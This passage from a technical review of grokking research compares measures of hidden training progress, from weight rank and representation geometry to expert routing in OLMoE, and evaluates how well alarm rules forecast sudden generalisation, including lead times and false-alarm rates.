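Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tie compression much more closely to the jump. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and focused on the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons. Part of the early fall in this matrix's rank is unrelated to generalising. With their settings, weight decay alone shrinks the random starting weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000, which lowers the rank in every network. They therefore measured compression only from that point on.

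All 29 networks that generalised fitted their training set within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The rank fell fastest about 900 steps after each network reached 95% test accuracy, and the times of the two events had a correlation of 0.99. The timing of the fall therefore depended on when the network generalised, not on when it memorised. The fall usually began before test accuracy reached 95%, but in 28 of the 29 networks it began only after test accuracy had passed 10%.

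Networks that memorised without generalising compressed much less. From step 4,000 on, their rank fell by 15–23%, compared with about 60% in those that generalised. Six of these seven comparison runs used weaker weight decay, which could account for part of the difference, but the seventh used the same strength as the main runs. Mehendale and Chopra tested random labels only on multilayer perceptrons. The rank of these perceptrons fell by about 1% in the five trained on random labels and by about 10% in those that generalised.

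Effective rank can drop without the network discarding anything. The perceptron's rank fell mainly because its largest singular value doubled long after the jump while the weaker directions kept their size, as in the second matrix in the example. Mehendale and Chopra traced this to the optimiser, and the rank did not fall with a different optimiser setting.

They also counted how many directions the network's outputs depended on by deleting a matrix's weakest directions until the outputs changed by more than 10%. In the transformer, the number of directions needed fell from 27–53 per matrix before the jump to 8–13 after it. In the perceptron, it stayed around 122 of 128. The number needed to keep 99% of the perceptron's test accuracy did fall, from 110 to 65, but only because the network had come to score correct answers further above wrong ones, so it could lose more directions before its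 answers changed.

### How far the two results conflict

The two papers date different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mehendale and Chopra record when the rank falls fastest, while Truong records when it has almost stopped falling. A rank can fall fastest 900 steps after the jump and still take another 20,000 steps to settle. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer runs were too short to show such a slow decline. They ended at step 25,000, at most 18,500 steps after the jump, and Truong measured a typical lag of about 27,000 steps in a similar transformer.

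The result also depends on which matrix is measured. Mehendale and Chopra found that the number of directions needed in the embedding began to fall later than in the other matrices they measured, and kept falling after the jump. This is consistent with Truong's result, which also came from the embedding.

Two findings about transformers without layer normalisation still seem to conflict. Truong found that 87% of the compression came before the jump, while Mehendale and Chopra found that 63% came after it. Much of the difference is probably because Truong counted from the beginning of training, which includes the early shrinkage of the random weights that Mehendale and Chopra left out. Applying both timing rules to the same matrices in longer runs would settle the question.

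Neither paper supports the idea that a network generalises because it first becomes low-rank. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by limiting the rank of a matrix from the start of training. They wrote the matrix as a product of two others, which affects training even when it does not limit the rank, so they compared each limited network with one that used a full-rank product. For the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons, networks with the full-rank product generalised at around step 14,100 on average, and a limit of 32 directions made almost no difference. Tighter limits delayed generalisation or prevented it in some runs, although the finished solution needed only about 13 directions. Limiting the rank of the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising in the time allowed.

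The experiment provides no evidence that low rank makes a network generalise sooner. However, there were only five runs for each limit, and limiting the rank from the start may block routes to the solution that a network could otherwise have used. Without the full-rank product for comparison, low rank would have seemed to speed up generalisation in the perceptron, because writing its first matrix as a product made it generalise seven to eight times sooner even with no limit on the rank.

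### Simpler measures and a later collapse

Golechha's *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (2024) introduced three measures for networks that classify real-world data, none of which needs compression or singular values. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), activation sparsity measures how many neurons are inactive, absolute weight entropy measures how widely the sizes of the weights are spread, and approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the network's predictions change after 10% of its weights are set to zero.

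Golechha found that all three measures correlated more strongly with grokking than the weight norm did, and that networks could grok with norms outside the range where earlier work had expected it. This is further evidence that a particular weight norm does not cause grokking. But a measure that correlates with the rise in test accuracy may not register a later fall.

Prakash and Martin, in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), found such a fall. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. The network memorised the images and later generalised, but very late in training its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The weight norm and Golechha's three measures tracked memorisation and generalisation, but did not distinguish the generalising network from the same network after its collapse.

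One measure that did distinguish them is α, a number that describes how a layer's singular values are distributed, and in particular how common very large ones are. Prakash and Martin consider a value near 2 ideal, and α dropped below 2 before the collapse. They also shuffled the weights within each layer, which should destroy any learned structure, and found that some unusually large singular values remained. Both signs come from the weights alone, so they could reveal a collapse without test data. A complexity curve that ended soon after the jump would not have included the collapse.

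## Reading progress from internal representations, from small networks to language models

Weight norm, compressed size and the learning coefficient all describe a network's weights. Researchers can also feed the network examples and record its internal activity. Just before the last layer, the network has turned each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. The last layer can separate inputs by answer more easily if those with the same answer lie close together and those with different answers lie far apart. Researchers can measure this without knowing how the network solves its task, but how useful the result is as a warning depends on which examples they choose.

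### Distances between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a simple version, the inter/intra-class distance ratio. A class here is the set of all inputs with the same correct answer, so arithmetic modulo 97 has 97 classes. If μ(c) is the average representation of class c, the ratio is

ILDR = average of ‖μ(c) − μ(c′)‖² over all pairs of classes / average of ‖φ(x) − μ(c)‖² within classes

where φ(x) is the representation of an input x that belongs to class c. Here is an invented case with two classes, two points in each and two coordinates per point:

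| | Class A | Class B | Between classes | Within classes | ILDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0), (0, 4) | (2, 0), (2, 4) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Late | (0, 1), (0, 3) | (4, 1), (4, 3) | 16 | 1 | 16 |

Doubling every coordinate would leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio therefore avoids a weakness of Gu and colleagues' distance between neighbouring embeddings, which weight decay could change just by shrinking the whole representation.

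Golwala mostly trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with 30% of the pairs, and computed the ratio every 100 steps on up to 1,500 held-out pairs. The signal came when the ratio exceeded 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and the jump was the first evaluation with held-out accuracy above 95%. In eight runs on multiplication, the jump came between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the signal came an average of 950 steps earlier, with a standard deviation of 250. A similar rule based on the weight norm gave a signal an average of 450 steps after the jump. In single runs on harder tasks, the ratio gave a signal 2,900 steps before the jump for division and 14,800 steps before it for combining rearrangements of five objects. The weight norm also gave an early signal on the rearrangements, 12,600 steps before the jump.

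The rule gave no advance signal when the network had more training data. With 40% of the pairs, the signal came 500 steps after the jump, and with 50% the two coincided. Golwala attributes this to the representation and the accuracy improving almost together when data are plentiful. The rule itself is at least partly responsible, because these networks generalised at around step 3,000, when the rule takes its baseline, so it could not have given an earlier signal.

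A more serious limitation is that the ratio needs labelled held-out examples, and anyone who has those can also plot test accuracy. Golwala uses them so that memorised examples can't inflate the ratio. In five runs, Golwala measured test accuracy 200 steps after the signal as 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. Guessing would give about 1%, so accuracy had begun to rise in all five. The signal's lead over the first visible improvement was therefore probably much shorter than its lead over the 95% mark. Golwala did not compare the ratio with test loss. Because accuracy after the signal varied so widely, the signal is also a poor guide to how soon the jump will finish.

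Golwala also changed the training settings when the signal appeared, using three runs for each change. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed the jump from about step 5,600 to about 16,300 on average. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept two of the three networks from generalising within 20,000 steps. These settings evidently still matter at that stage. But Golwala didn't make the same changes at other times, so the experiment is no evidence that the signal marks a special moment.

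### The hidden layers and the last layer

A representation can improve before the answers do if the last layer isn't yet using it well. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, study this by splitting the network into two parts,

f(x) = W φ(x)

where φ stands for all the hidden layers and W for the last layer, which they call the readout.

Their main measure of the hidden layers is the critical dimension, roughly the smallest number of random directions needed to separate the classes with flat boundaries at least half the time. A low value means the classes are easy to tell apart from many angles, not only the best one. Suppose two oval clouds of points have centres 4 apart, and each has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the centres. When the points are projected onto that line, the best boundary sorts 97.7% of them correctly, however wide the clouds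 are in the other direction. When they are projected onto a line at 60 degrees to it, accuracy is still 97.6% if the standard deviation in the other direction is 0.1, but falls to 59% if that standard deviation is 5.

To judge the readout, Chou and colleagues train a new last layer, a linear probe, on the frozen representation. If the probe does much better than the network on unseen examples, the network's own last layer is limiting its performance. They also compute an alignment score, which is high when representations are more similar for examples with the same label than for examples with different labels. Under idealised conditions, this score is proportional to how fast the loss would begin to fall if a new last layer started learning from zero. A higher score on the training examples than on the test examples means the readout is learning in a direction that favours the training set.

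Chou and colleagues applied these measures to transformers and multilayer perceptrons trained on modular addition, rearrangements of five objects and sparse parity. The critical dimension began falling well before test accuracy rose sharply. On training examples, 20% to 80% of its total drop came before that rise, and on test examples 5% to 50% did. The gap in alignment between training and test examples was typically widest after the network had fitted its training set, and it shrank as the network generalised. The gap stayed much smaller in comparison runs where generalisation was not delayed.

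So in grokking both parts of the network start changing early, but the readout settles on a solution that fits the training examples while the hidden layers are still slowly arranging the inputs in a way that works for all inputs. This counts against a strict reading of Kumar and colleagues' account, in which the features stay practically fixed until the jump, but fits a looser reading, in which they change slowly at first. The evidence varies by task, since an early drop of 5% is close to no early progress, and only one of the three sparse-parity transformers grokked clearly.

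The critical dimension may avoid the main drawback of Golwala's ratio. Critical dimension values on training and test examples mostly rose and fell together, even while training and test accuracy diverged. If that held in general, a researcher could follow progress on unseen inputs using only the training set. But the agreement weakened around the jump, when it would matter most, and Chou and colleagues set no threshold and made no forecasts. All their measures also describe only the final hidden layer, so they would miss progress still confined to earlier layers.

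### Recovering from a bad start

The same measures suggest that some reported delays reflect damage to the representation rather than hidden progress. *Omnigrok*, by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, induced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and training on only 1,000 images. When Chou and colleagues repeated this, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose during the plateau, showing that training was damaging the representation. Test accuracy rose only afterwards, and the network finished at about 80%. Chou and colleagues point out that a support vector machine, a much older method, reaches about 98% on these digits, though that figure probably comes from training on far more images.

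With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the damage disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore call the original case spurious. They changed the weights and the amount of data together, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The original case still meets the usual definition of grokking, but a progress measure based on steady hidden improvement would have moved in the wrong direction.

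The hidden layers also deteriorate in double descent over training time, in which test accuracy rises, falls and then recovers within a single run. Chou and colleagues produced it by training an image classifier on photographs with 10% or 20% wrong labels; without the wrong labels, test accuracy never fell. As test accuracy fell, the critical dimension rose and the probe stopped improving, which indicates that the representation was getting worse. During the recovery, the wrongly labelled examples came to have the highest alignment, which suggests that they were now driving the readout. A probe could still predict the correct labels better than the network did. In this case the hidden layers get worse first and the readout then fits the wrong labels, whereas in grokking the readout fits the training data while the hidden layers are still improving.

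### An early measure that needs no labels

In 2024, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, had tried to follow grokking without using labels at all. They measured how neurons share information. Neurons are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic if the information appears only when several are read together. For n neurons, the measure is

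Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(one) − H(all the others)]

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Three copies of one coin toss give 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1, which indicates redundancy. Two separate coin tosses, plus a third bit that records whether they match, give 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1, which indicates synergy, because no two of these bits are related but any two determine the third.

In a small network with 250 hidden neurons that learned addition modulo 97, synergy had an early peak in runs that later generalised. Runs with extremely strong weight decay never generalised and had lower synergy. Clauw and colleagues treated this as preliminary and said it needed more models and proper statistical tests. The method is also hard to scale. They had to merge even this network's neurons into ten groups before they could search the combinations.

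### Alignment between weights and activity

The log-alignment ratio is far cheaper, and its promoters have tried it on both small networks and a model with 3 billion parameters. Other researchers had introduced it to help choose learning rates for large models. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, apply it to the last layer's matrix W, which turns a representation of n numbers into logits. If X is a batch of representations, then

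LAR = logₙ ( rms(WX) / (rms(W) × rms(X)) )

where rms is the root mean square, a typical size of the numbers in a matrix. The ratio is high when the representations point in the directions that the matrix amplifies most. Shehper and Vaswani show that it also equals

LAR = 1 + ½ logₙ Σ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the matrix's total squared strength that lies in direction i, and qᵢ is the corresponding share for the representations. If both are spread evenly over the same k directions, the sum is 1/k, and solving for k gives an effective dimension:

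k = n^(2(1 − LAR))

With n = 4, some simple cases are:

| Matrix shares p | Representation shares q | LAR | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.5 | 4 |
| ½, ½, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.5 | 4 |

In the last row, the matrix uses a single direction but the estimate is still 4, so k is reliable only if the weights and representations have concentrated together.

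Shehper and Vaswani trained two-layer transformers with n = 128 on the 12 tables of operations that Power and colleagues used, with half of each table as training data. The ratio began near 0.5, dipped briefly and then rose. It ended above 0.65 in networks that generalised and at or below 0.65 in those that did not. A ratio of 0.65 corresponds to about 30 directions. To check the estimates, they counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the representations. The typical error was 2.7 directions at the end of successful runs, 8.6 at the jump and 24.9 at memorisation, the start of the plateau, where the formula always gave too low a number. A rising ratio would not be enough to predict a jump, since the ratio also rose in networks that never generalised. It continued to rise after the jump, which fits Truong's finding that the embedding's effective rank keeps falling long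 after a network has generalised.

### A 3-billion-parameter model that overfits

For the larger model, Shehper and Vaswani used datasets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens and trained on 2 billion tokens in every run. The model therefore went through the smallest dataset about ten times but did not repeat any of the largest. They trained on each dataset with two optimisers, Adam and Muon, for a total of ten runs. In five of them the model overfitted, meaning that its loss on held-out text began to rise.

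On the largest dataset, the ratio peaked at just under 0.7, declined slowly and then levelled off. It fell much faster in the runs that overfitted. With Muon, for example, it dropped by 0.026 between steps 3,000 and 4,000 on the smallest dataset and by 0.003 on the largest. The difference between a run's ratio and the largest-dataset run's ratio followed much the same curve as the generalisation gap (held-out loss minus training loss). Under Adam, effective rank only weakly separated overfitting runs from healthy ones.

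This comparison uses no held-out text, but it needs a second training run on a much larger dataset. For most developers, setting aside some text would be cheaper. Measuring how fast the ratio falls needs no second run, and the fall did speed up before the held-out loss began to rise. But under Adam, the ratio also fell unusually fast on 800 million tokens, where the model had not overfitted by the end of training. Shehper and Vaswani think the model was about to overfit, but the fast fall could equally have been a false alarm.

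These models also moved from generalising towards memorising, the opposite of a network that groks. The experiment supports using the ratio to detect overfitting, but provides little evidence on whether the ratio could signal a new ability, because no ability emerged suddenly during it.

As a language model improves during ordinary training, the number of directions in use can rise as well as fall. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), a measure of dimension in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights dropped sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again late in training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports consistent phases across the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, in which a lower effective rank went with higher accuracy on science questions. A fall in dimension can therefore mean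 different things at different stages.

### Splitting the loss into groups of examples

A single number for a whole language model is also likely to average out jumps in particular skills, and the examples in ordinary text aren't sorted by skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for skills automatically by grouping examples whose losses change at the same times.

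Plain loss curves are not enough for this because one example may need several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved. For a small step, the part that belongs to direction b is approximately

(slope of the example's loss along b) × (distance moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose that an example's loss has slopes of −2 and 1 along two directions, and that the weights move 0.1 along each. The parts are −0.2 and 0.1, so the loss falls by 0.1 and the curve hides the fact that the two movements had opposite effects. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss of a checkpoint curved most sharply, and grouped the examples separately for each direction.

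Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. Grouping the plain loss curves mostly separated the digits of the answer, because the network learned them at different times. It didn't isolate carrying, the step in which 7 + 5 adds 1 to the next column. At most 51% of the examples in any group involved a carry. When they also split the loss by direction, examples with a carry made up 97% of one group. With this full method, 35.5% of the groups had their main change after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened, compared with none for plain loss curves.

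The method also found recognisable groups in a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The loss along another direction fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose slightly for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list.

These results are good evidence that a flat average hides learning in specific skills, but weaker evidence that the learning is sudden. The method dates a "breakthrough" to the moment when a curve's slope changes most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. Kangaslahti and colleagues also dropped examples whose loss rose along a direction, which removed nearly half of the examples on average in the addition task. They built the set of directions from checkpoints across the whole run, so the method can be used to analyse a finished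 run but would need changes to monitor one in progress.

### Paths through a mixture of experts

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, also divided the data into groups, but they studied a language model of practical size, the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMoE. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen in successive layers form a path through the model, and they looked for signs of progress in these paths.

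They first had to define memorisation for a model that sees most of its training text about once. They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint where its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value at all later checkpoints. They set the threshold separately for each subject, so that 20–25% of the sampled texts qualified before the end of training.

This is far from memorisation as measured by Feldman's leave-one-out score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a text's loss can settle before the model has trained on that text. The model is then predicting the text from what it learned elsewhere, which is generalisation. The definition also depends on the final loss, which nobody knows until training ends.

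Li and colleagues measured generalisation with standard benchmarks in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry. They tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints, each first briefly fine-tuned to follow instructions. Scores generally began to improve steadily only after many training texts had met the memorisation criterion, and more texts had to meet it for mathematics and programming than for common sense and chemistry.

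Li and colleagues then grouped training texts by when they counted as memorised, and test questions by when the model began to answer them reliably. They paired the text groups with the question groups whose wording was most similar. In four pairs from mathematics, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the texts had flattened, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this "local grokking", in which accuracy jumps at different times for different groups of data.

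Much of this pattern results from the sorting. If a model guessed at random at all ten checkpoints, and a researcher selected the questions it last got wrong at the fifth, accuracy on those questions would rise from 0 to 100% at the sixth, although the model had learned nothing. The sorting also guarantees the flat loss, because a text joins a group only if its loss stays flat. It does not guarantee the longer waits for later groups, but the evidence for those comes from four pairs and from checkpoints about 120,000 steps apart.

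### Two measures of routing

The routing results don't depend on how the test questions were sorted. To describe a text's path, Li and colleagues ranked the experts in each layer by the weight the router gave them and kept the top ones until they accounted for 70% of the weight. The distance between two paths is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. For example, if one text uses experts 3 and 1, then 5, then 9, and another uses 3, then 5, then 2, the distance is 2, because removing expert 1 and replacing 9 with 2 makes the paths equal.

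At the start of training, nearly all texts took the same path. The paths then diverged, but after the texts counted as memorised, the paths of texts on the same subject became more alike. The early layers changed most, while paths in the last layer continued to diverge. Li and colleagues interpret the convergence as a sign that the model had learned methods it could apply across related texts.

Their other measure, consistency, describes how smooth a single text's path through the experts is from layer to layer. Every expert has a list of numbers that the router uses to decide when to choose it. Averaging these lists, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, gives one list per layer, and consistency is the average similarity between the lists of neighbouring layers. The printed formula subtracts this average from 1, which would give smoother paths lower scores, but in the reported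 results higher scores mean smoother paths. Consistency kept rising after the loss had flattened. The measure assumes that experts in neighbouring layers are comparable, although they are trained separately.

Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely across the four subjects, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 for path distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. Their correlations with the loss on separate validation texts ranged from −0.58 to 0.55, with no consistent sign.

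These numbers are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues included only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its steady rise. Judging from the rank correlations they report, this left about four to six checkpoints per subject. With so few points, any two quantities that both change steadily will be highly correlated. The number of training steps would probably have correlated as strongly, but they don't report that comparison. They also excluded the earlier period, when a warning would have been useful.

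Their other checks are more convincing. Paths for mathematics texts did not steadily converge with those for programming texts, so the convergence within each subject isn't just a general drift in the router. How evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in path distance. A much smaller mixture of experts, with 55 million parameters, showed the same two trends. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a one-layer mixture of experts, which gets tighter as routing becomes simpler. But the proof assumes that routing is fixed, so it doesn't cover the routing changes they observed during training.

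### Is it grokking?

The delay that Li and colleagues describe in OLMoE is probably a different phenomenon from grokking in small networks. In grokking, a network fits its training examples but at first fails on held-out examples of the same task. OLMoE trained on most of its text about once, so its loss on text it had not yet reached was a test loss, and a low value meant that it had generalised at predicting text. Its delay was between predicting text well and answering benchmark questions, which are different tasks.

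Li and colleagues say that the usual kind of grokking, with one jump for most of the data, does not occur in language-model training. Their stronger finding is that the model keeps reorganising its paths while the loss on the same texts stays flat. This hidden change resembles what the small networks showed, but it doesn't require a general solution to replace an earlier memorising one.

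## Can these measures predict the jump?

Many of the measures described so far change before test accuracy jumps. But a researcher who looks back over a finished run already knows that the jump came, and a forecast has to work without that knowledge. It needs an alarm rule, such as "sound the alarm when the measure passes 0.1", which the researcher fixes before seeing the test runs. The lead time is then

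lead = step of the jump − step of the alarm

and a negative lead means that the alarm came too late. The test must also include runs in which the jump never comes, because only those can show how often the rule gives a false alarm. Without them, a rule that sounded the alarm at the first step of every run would look perfect.

Researchers often report the rank correlation between alarms and jumps, which is 1 if both come in the same order across runs. Here are four invented runs with three alarm rules:

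| Run | Jump | Alarm A | Alarm B | Alarm C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 4,200 | 500 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 5,950 | 5,050 | 500 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 6,950 | 5,900 | 500 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 7,950 | 6,750 | 500 |

Alarms A and B both have a rank correlation of 1 with the timing of the jump. But A comes only 50 steps before the jump, when it has practically begun, while B comes 800 to 1,250 steps before. Alarm C has by far the longest lead, but it doesn't predict which network will jump first.

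If a run ends without a jump, an alarm may still have been correct, because the network might have jumped with more training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, therefore builds runs in which the ability cannot form, for example by removing the training data that would teach it, so that any alarm on them is certainly false.

### Early oscillations in the loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to save computing time by forecasting which training settings were promising, without training every network to the end. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on unseen pairs after 10,000 steps. Oscillation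 and final accuracy formed similar patterns when plotted against the two settings.

Such a comparison might help to predict whether a network will generalise, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues also used "grokking" for any run that generalised, with or without a delay. Their evidence is that two plots look similar. They set no threshold for predicting generalisation, so there is no false-alarm rate. High learning rates made the loss oscillate more without leading to generalisation, so strong oscillation alone would be a poor predictor.

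They did have a sensible rule for deciding that a run had failed. They fitted a curve to how long networks took to generalise with different amounts of training data, and gave up on a run if it had not generalised 1,000 steps after the curve predicted it would.

### Curvature of the loss landscape

The loss landscape is the loss pictured as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, looks for a warning in how curved this surface is. At intervals during training, Xu takes two batches of examples, A and B, and compares the weights after a step on A and then B with the weights after a step on B and then A. If the slope for each batch were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference. The commutator defect measures how much difference it makes:

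D = ‖θ(AB) − θ(BA)‖ / (‖η g(A)‖ × ‖η g(B)‖)

Here θ(AB) and θ(BA) are the two sets of weights, η is the step size, and g(A) and g(B) are the gradients on the two batches. The alarm sounds when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its typical value over the first three measurements.

Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97. Four led to grokking, and in all 12 runs of the main experiment the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. The networks never generalised on the other two operations, but their defect still rose to 30–50 times its early level, well past the tenfold mark. In the networks that generalised, it eventually rose more than 500-fold. The two groups are therefore easy to tell apart afterwards, but Xu notes that their curves overlap early on, when a warning would be useful.

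A follow-up by the same author, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applies the rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it counts the open brackets. The alarm came before the jump in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised and in at least 14 of the 15 Dyck runs.

For SCAN, the lead grew in proportion to T^1.18, where T is the step of the jump, with a close fit (R² = 0.990). Xu concludes that the warning improves when training is slow. But the lead is T minus the step of the alarm, so the lead and T are bound to be related. An alarm that always sounded at step 1,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps before a jump at step 2,000 and 99,000 steps before a jump at step 100,000. Those two points give an exponent of 1.17, even though an alarm at a fixed step can't predict when the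 jump will happen.

The SCAN alarms were not much better. They all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the jumps came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Two networks with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one jumped at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

The alarm's lead time also depends on which accuracy threshold counts as the jump. For one Dyck network, the alarm came at step 200, which was 400 steps before test accuracy reached 95% but 2,700 steps before it stayed at 98% or more for three evaluations. The paper reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but by this it means only that none of the six generalised. The alarm may still have gone off in those runs.

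Raising the defect artificially brought the jump forward on one task but not on another. On modular addition, Xu pushed the weights in the direction of the defect by up to 500 times the size of an ordinary gradient step, and the networks still generalised at the usual time. On the Dyck task, a single push roughly halved the time to the jump.

### A detector with a measured false-alarm rate

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report both lead times and false alarms. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and recorded the log probability of the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples every two steps. They summarised these 100 values by 19 quantiles, the levels below which 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the values lie. For each window of 500 steps, they fitted a linear rule that generates each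 set of quantiles from earlier ones. A large error means the network's answers are changing in a way a linear rule cannot reproduce.

The alarm sounds when this error exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row. Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 17 runs from new random starting points. Five of them grokked, reaching 99% test accuracy after a delay, and 12 did not. They also show what happens with other thresholds:

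| Alarm rule | Jumps caught in advance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

With the chosen rule, the median lead was 574 steps including late alarms and 1,068 excluding them. The small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 21% to 79%.

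The detector does much better at ranking finished runs. Given one run that grokked and one that did not, it scores the first higher about 93% of the time. But a live alarm needs a threshold, and the detector's threshold did not work on another 16 runs. It gave no alarms, although five of those runs grokked.

Some of the false alarms may have been very early warnings. The runs ended after 6,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues mention that some networks without weight decay generalise only after more than 500,000. A warning that far ahead would still be of little practical use.

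They also tried halving the learning rate whenever the alarm went off. This did not reliably speed up generalisation, and it prevented one of ten networks from generalising.

### Forecasts that fail when the training changes

Howe first tested forecasts on 466 grokking runs, which trained transformers on modular arithmetic and multilayer perceptrons on handwritten digits. Some runs included interventions that shaped the network's internal representation or held its weight norm fixed. These interventions changed the time of the jump by a factor of up to about 100.

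Forecasts worked well in familiar conditions. On ordinary runs with handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals predicted the jump a median of 10,400 steps ahead, or 60% of the delay, and gave no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. In a test on new runs, with the predictions registered beforehand, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then set the alarm rules using only ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The weight-norm rule now gave a median lead of zero. The interventions had held the norm at values where ordinary networks never generalise, but these networks generalised anyway. The same problem would affect Truong and colleagues' formula for the delay.

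The combined forecaster also failed, because it had used the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's representation still gave a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was more prone to false alarms. Howe got the best compromise by combining this probe with a range of norms known from earlier experiments, rather than a range fitted to the ordinary runs. The combination gave a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no jumps.

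The jump was harder to predict in networks trained on arithmetic. Some of these networks had formed the right internal structure but still did not generalise, and they showed more signs of progress than networks that were about to jump. No rule could give useful warnings for arithmetic while keeping false alarms at or below 5%.

Howe also describes a probe that needed no labels and at first seemed to predict the jump 34,200 steps in advance, which would have made it the best signal of all. When Howe tested it on new runs, it also predicted a jump in networks that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than the approaching jump.

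### A component that forms before the ability

The forecasts worked much better for a language-model ability with a known precursor. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. An induction head is an attention head that lets a model look back to what followed "Ada" the first time and predict "Lovelace". A previous-token head in an earlier layer first marks each token with the one before it, so "Lovelace" gets the mark "after Ada". The induction head then looks for a token with that mark and copies it. The induction head therefore can't work until the previous-token head is in place. Hoogland and colleagues also saw a circuit for continuing repeated text form in two stages.

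Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. They had identical settings and differed only in their random seeds. The jump was the point at which repetition made the correct token at least 7.4 times as likely (an advantage of 2 in the loss) at two evaluations in a row. The alarm sounded when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. For comparison, Howe tried an alarm based on the training loss, with the threshold chosen in hindsight to give it the best chance:

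| Alarm rule | Rank correlation with the jump | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss is like alarm A in the invented example. It ranks the networks just as well but gives almost no warning, and in the worst case its signal came 25 steps late.

To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None of them triggered the alarm.

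The 30 jumps all came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a single guess for all of them would not have been far off. Using the alarm narrowed this range from 1,750 steps to 300. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how much the lead varied, then predicted that each of the other 15 would jump between 825 and 1,125 steps after its alarm. All 15 predictions were correct.

### Three blind tests

Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it once on each of two new set-ups. In the first, with wider networks and less repetition, all ten jumps fell within the predicted intervals. In the second, with a new artificial language of the same kind, nine of ten did. The rule gave no false alarms on six networks that could not learn to copy.

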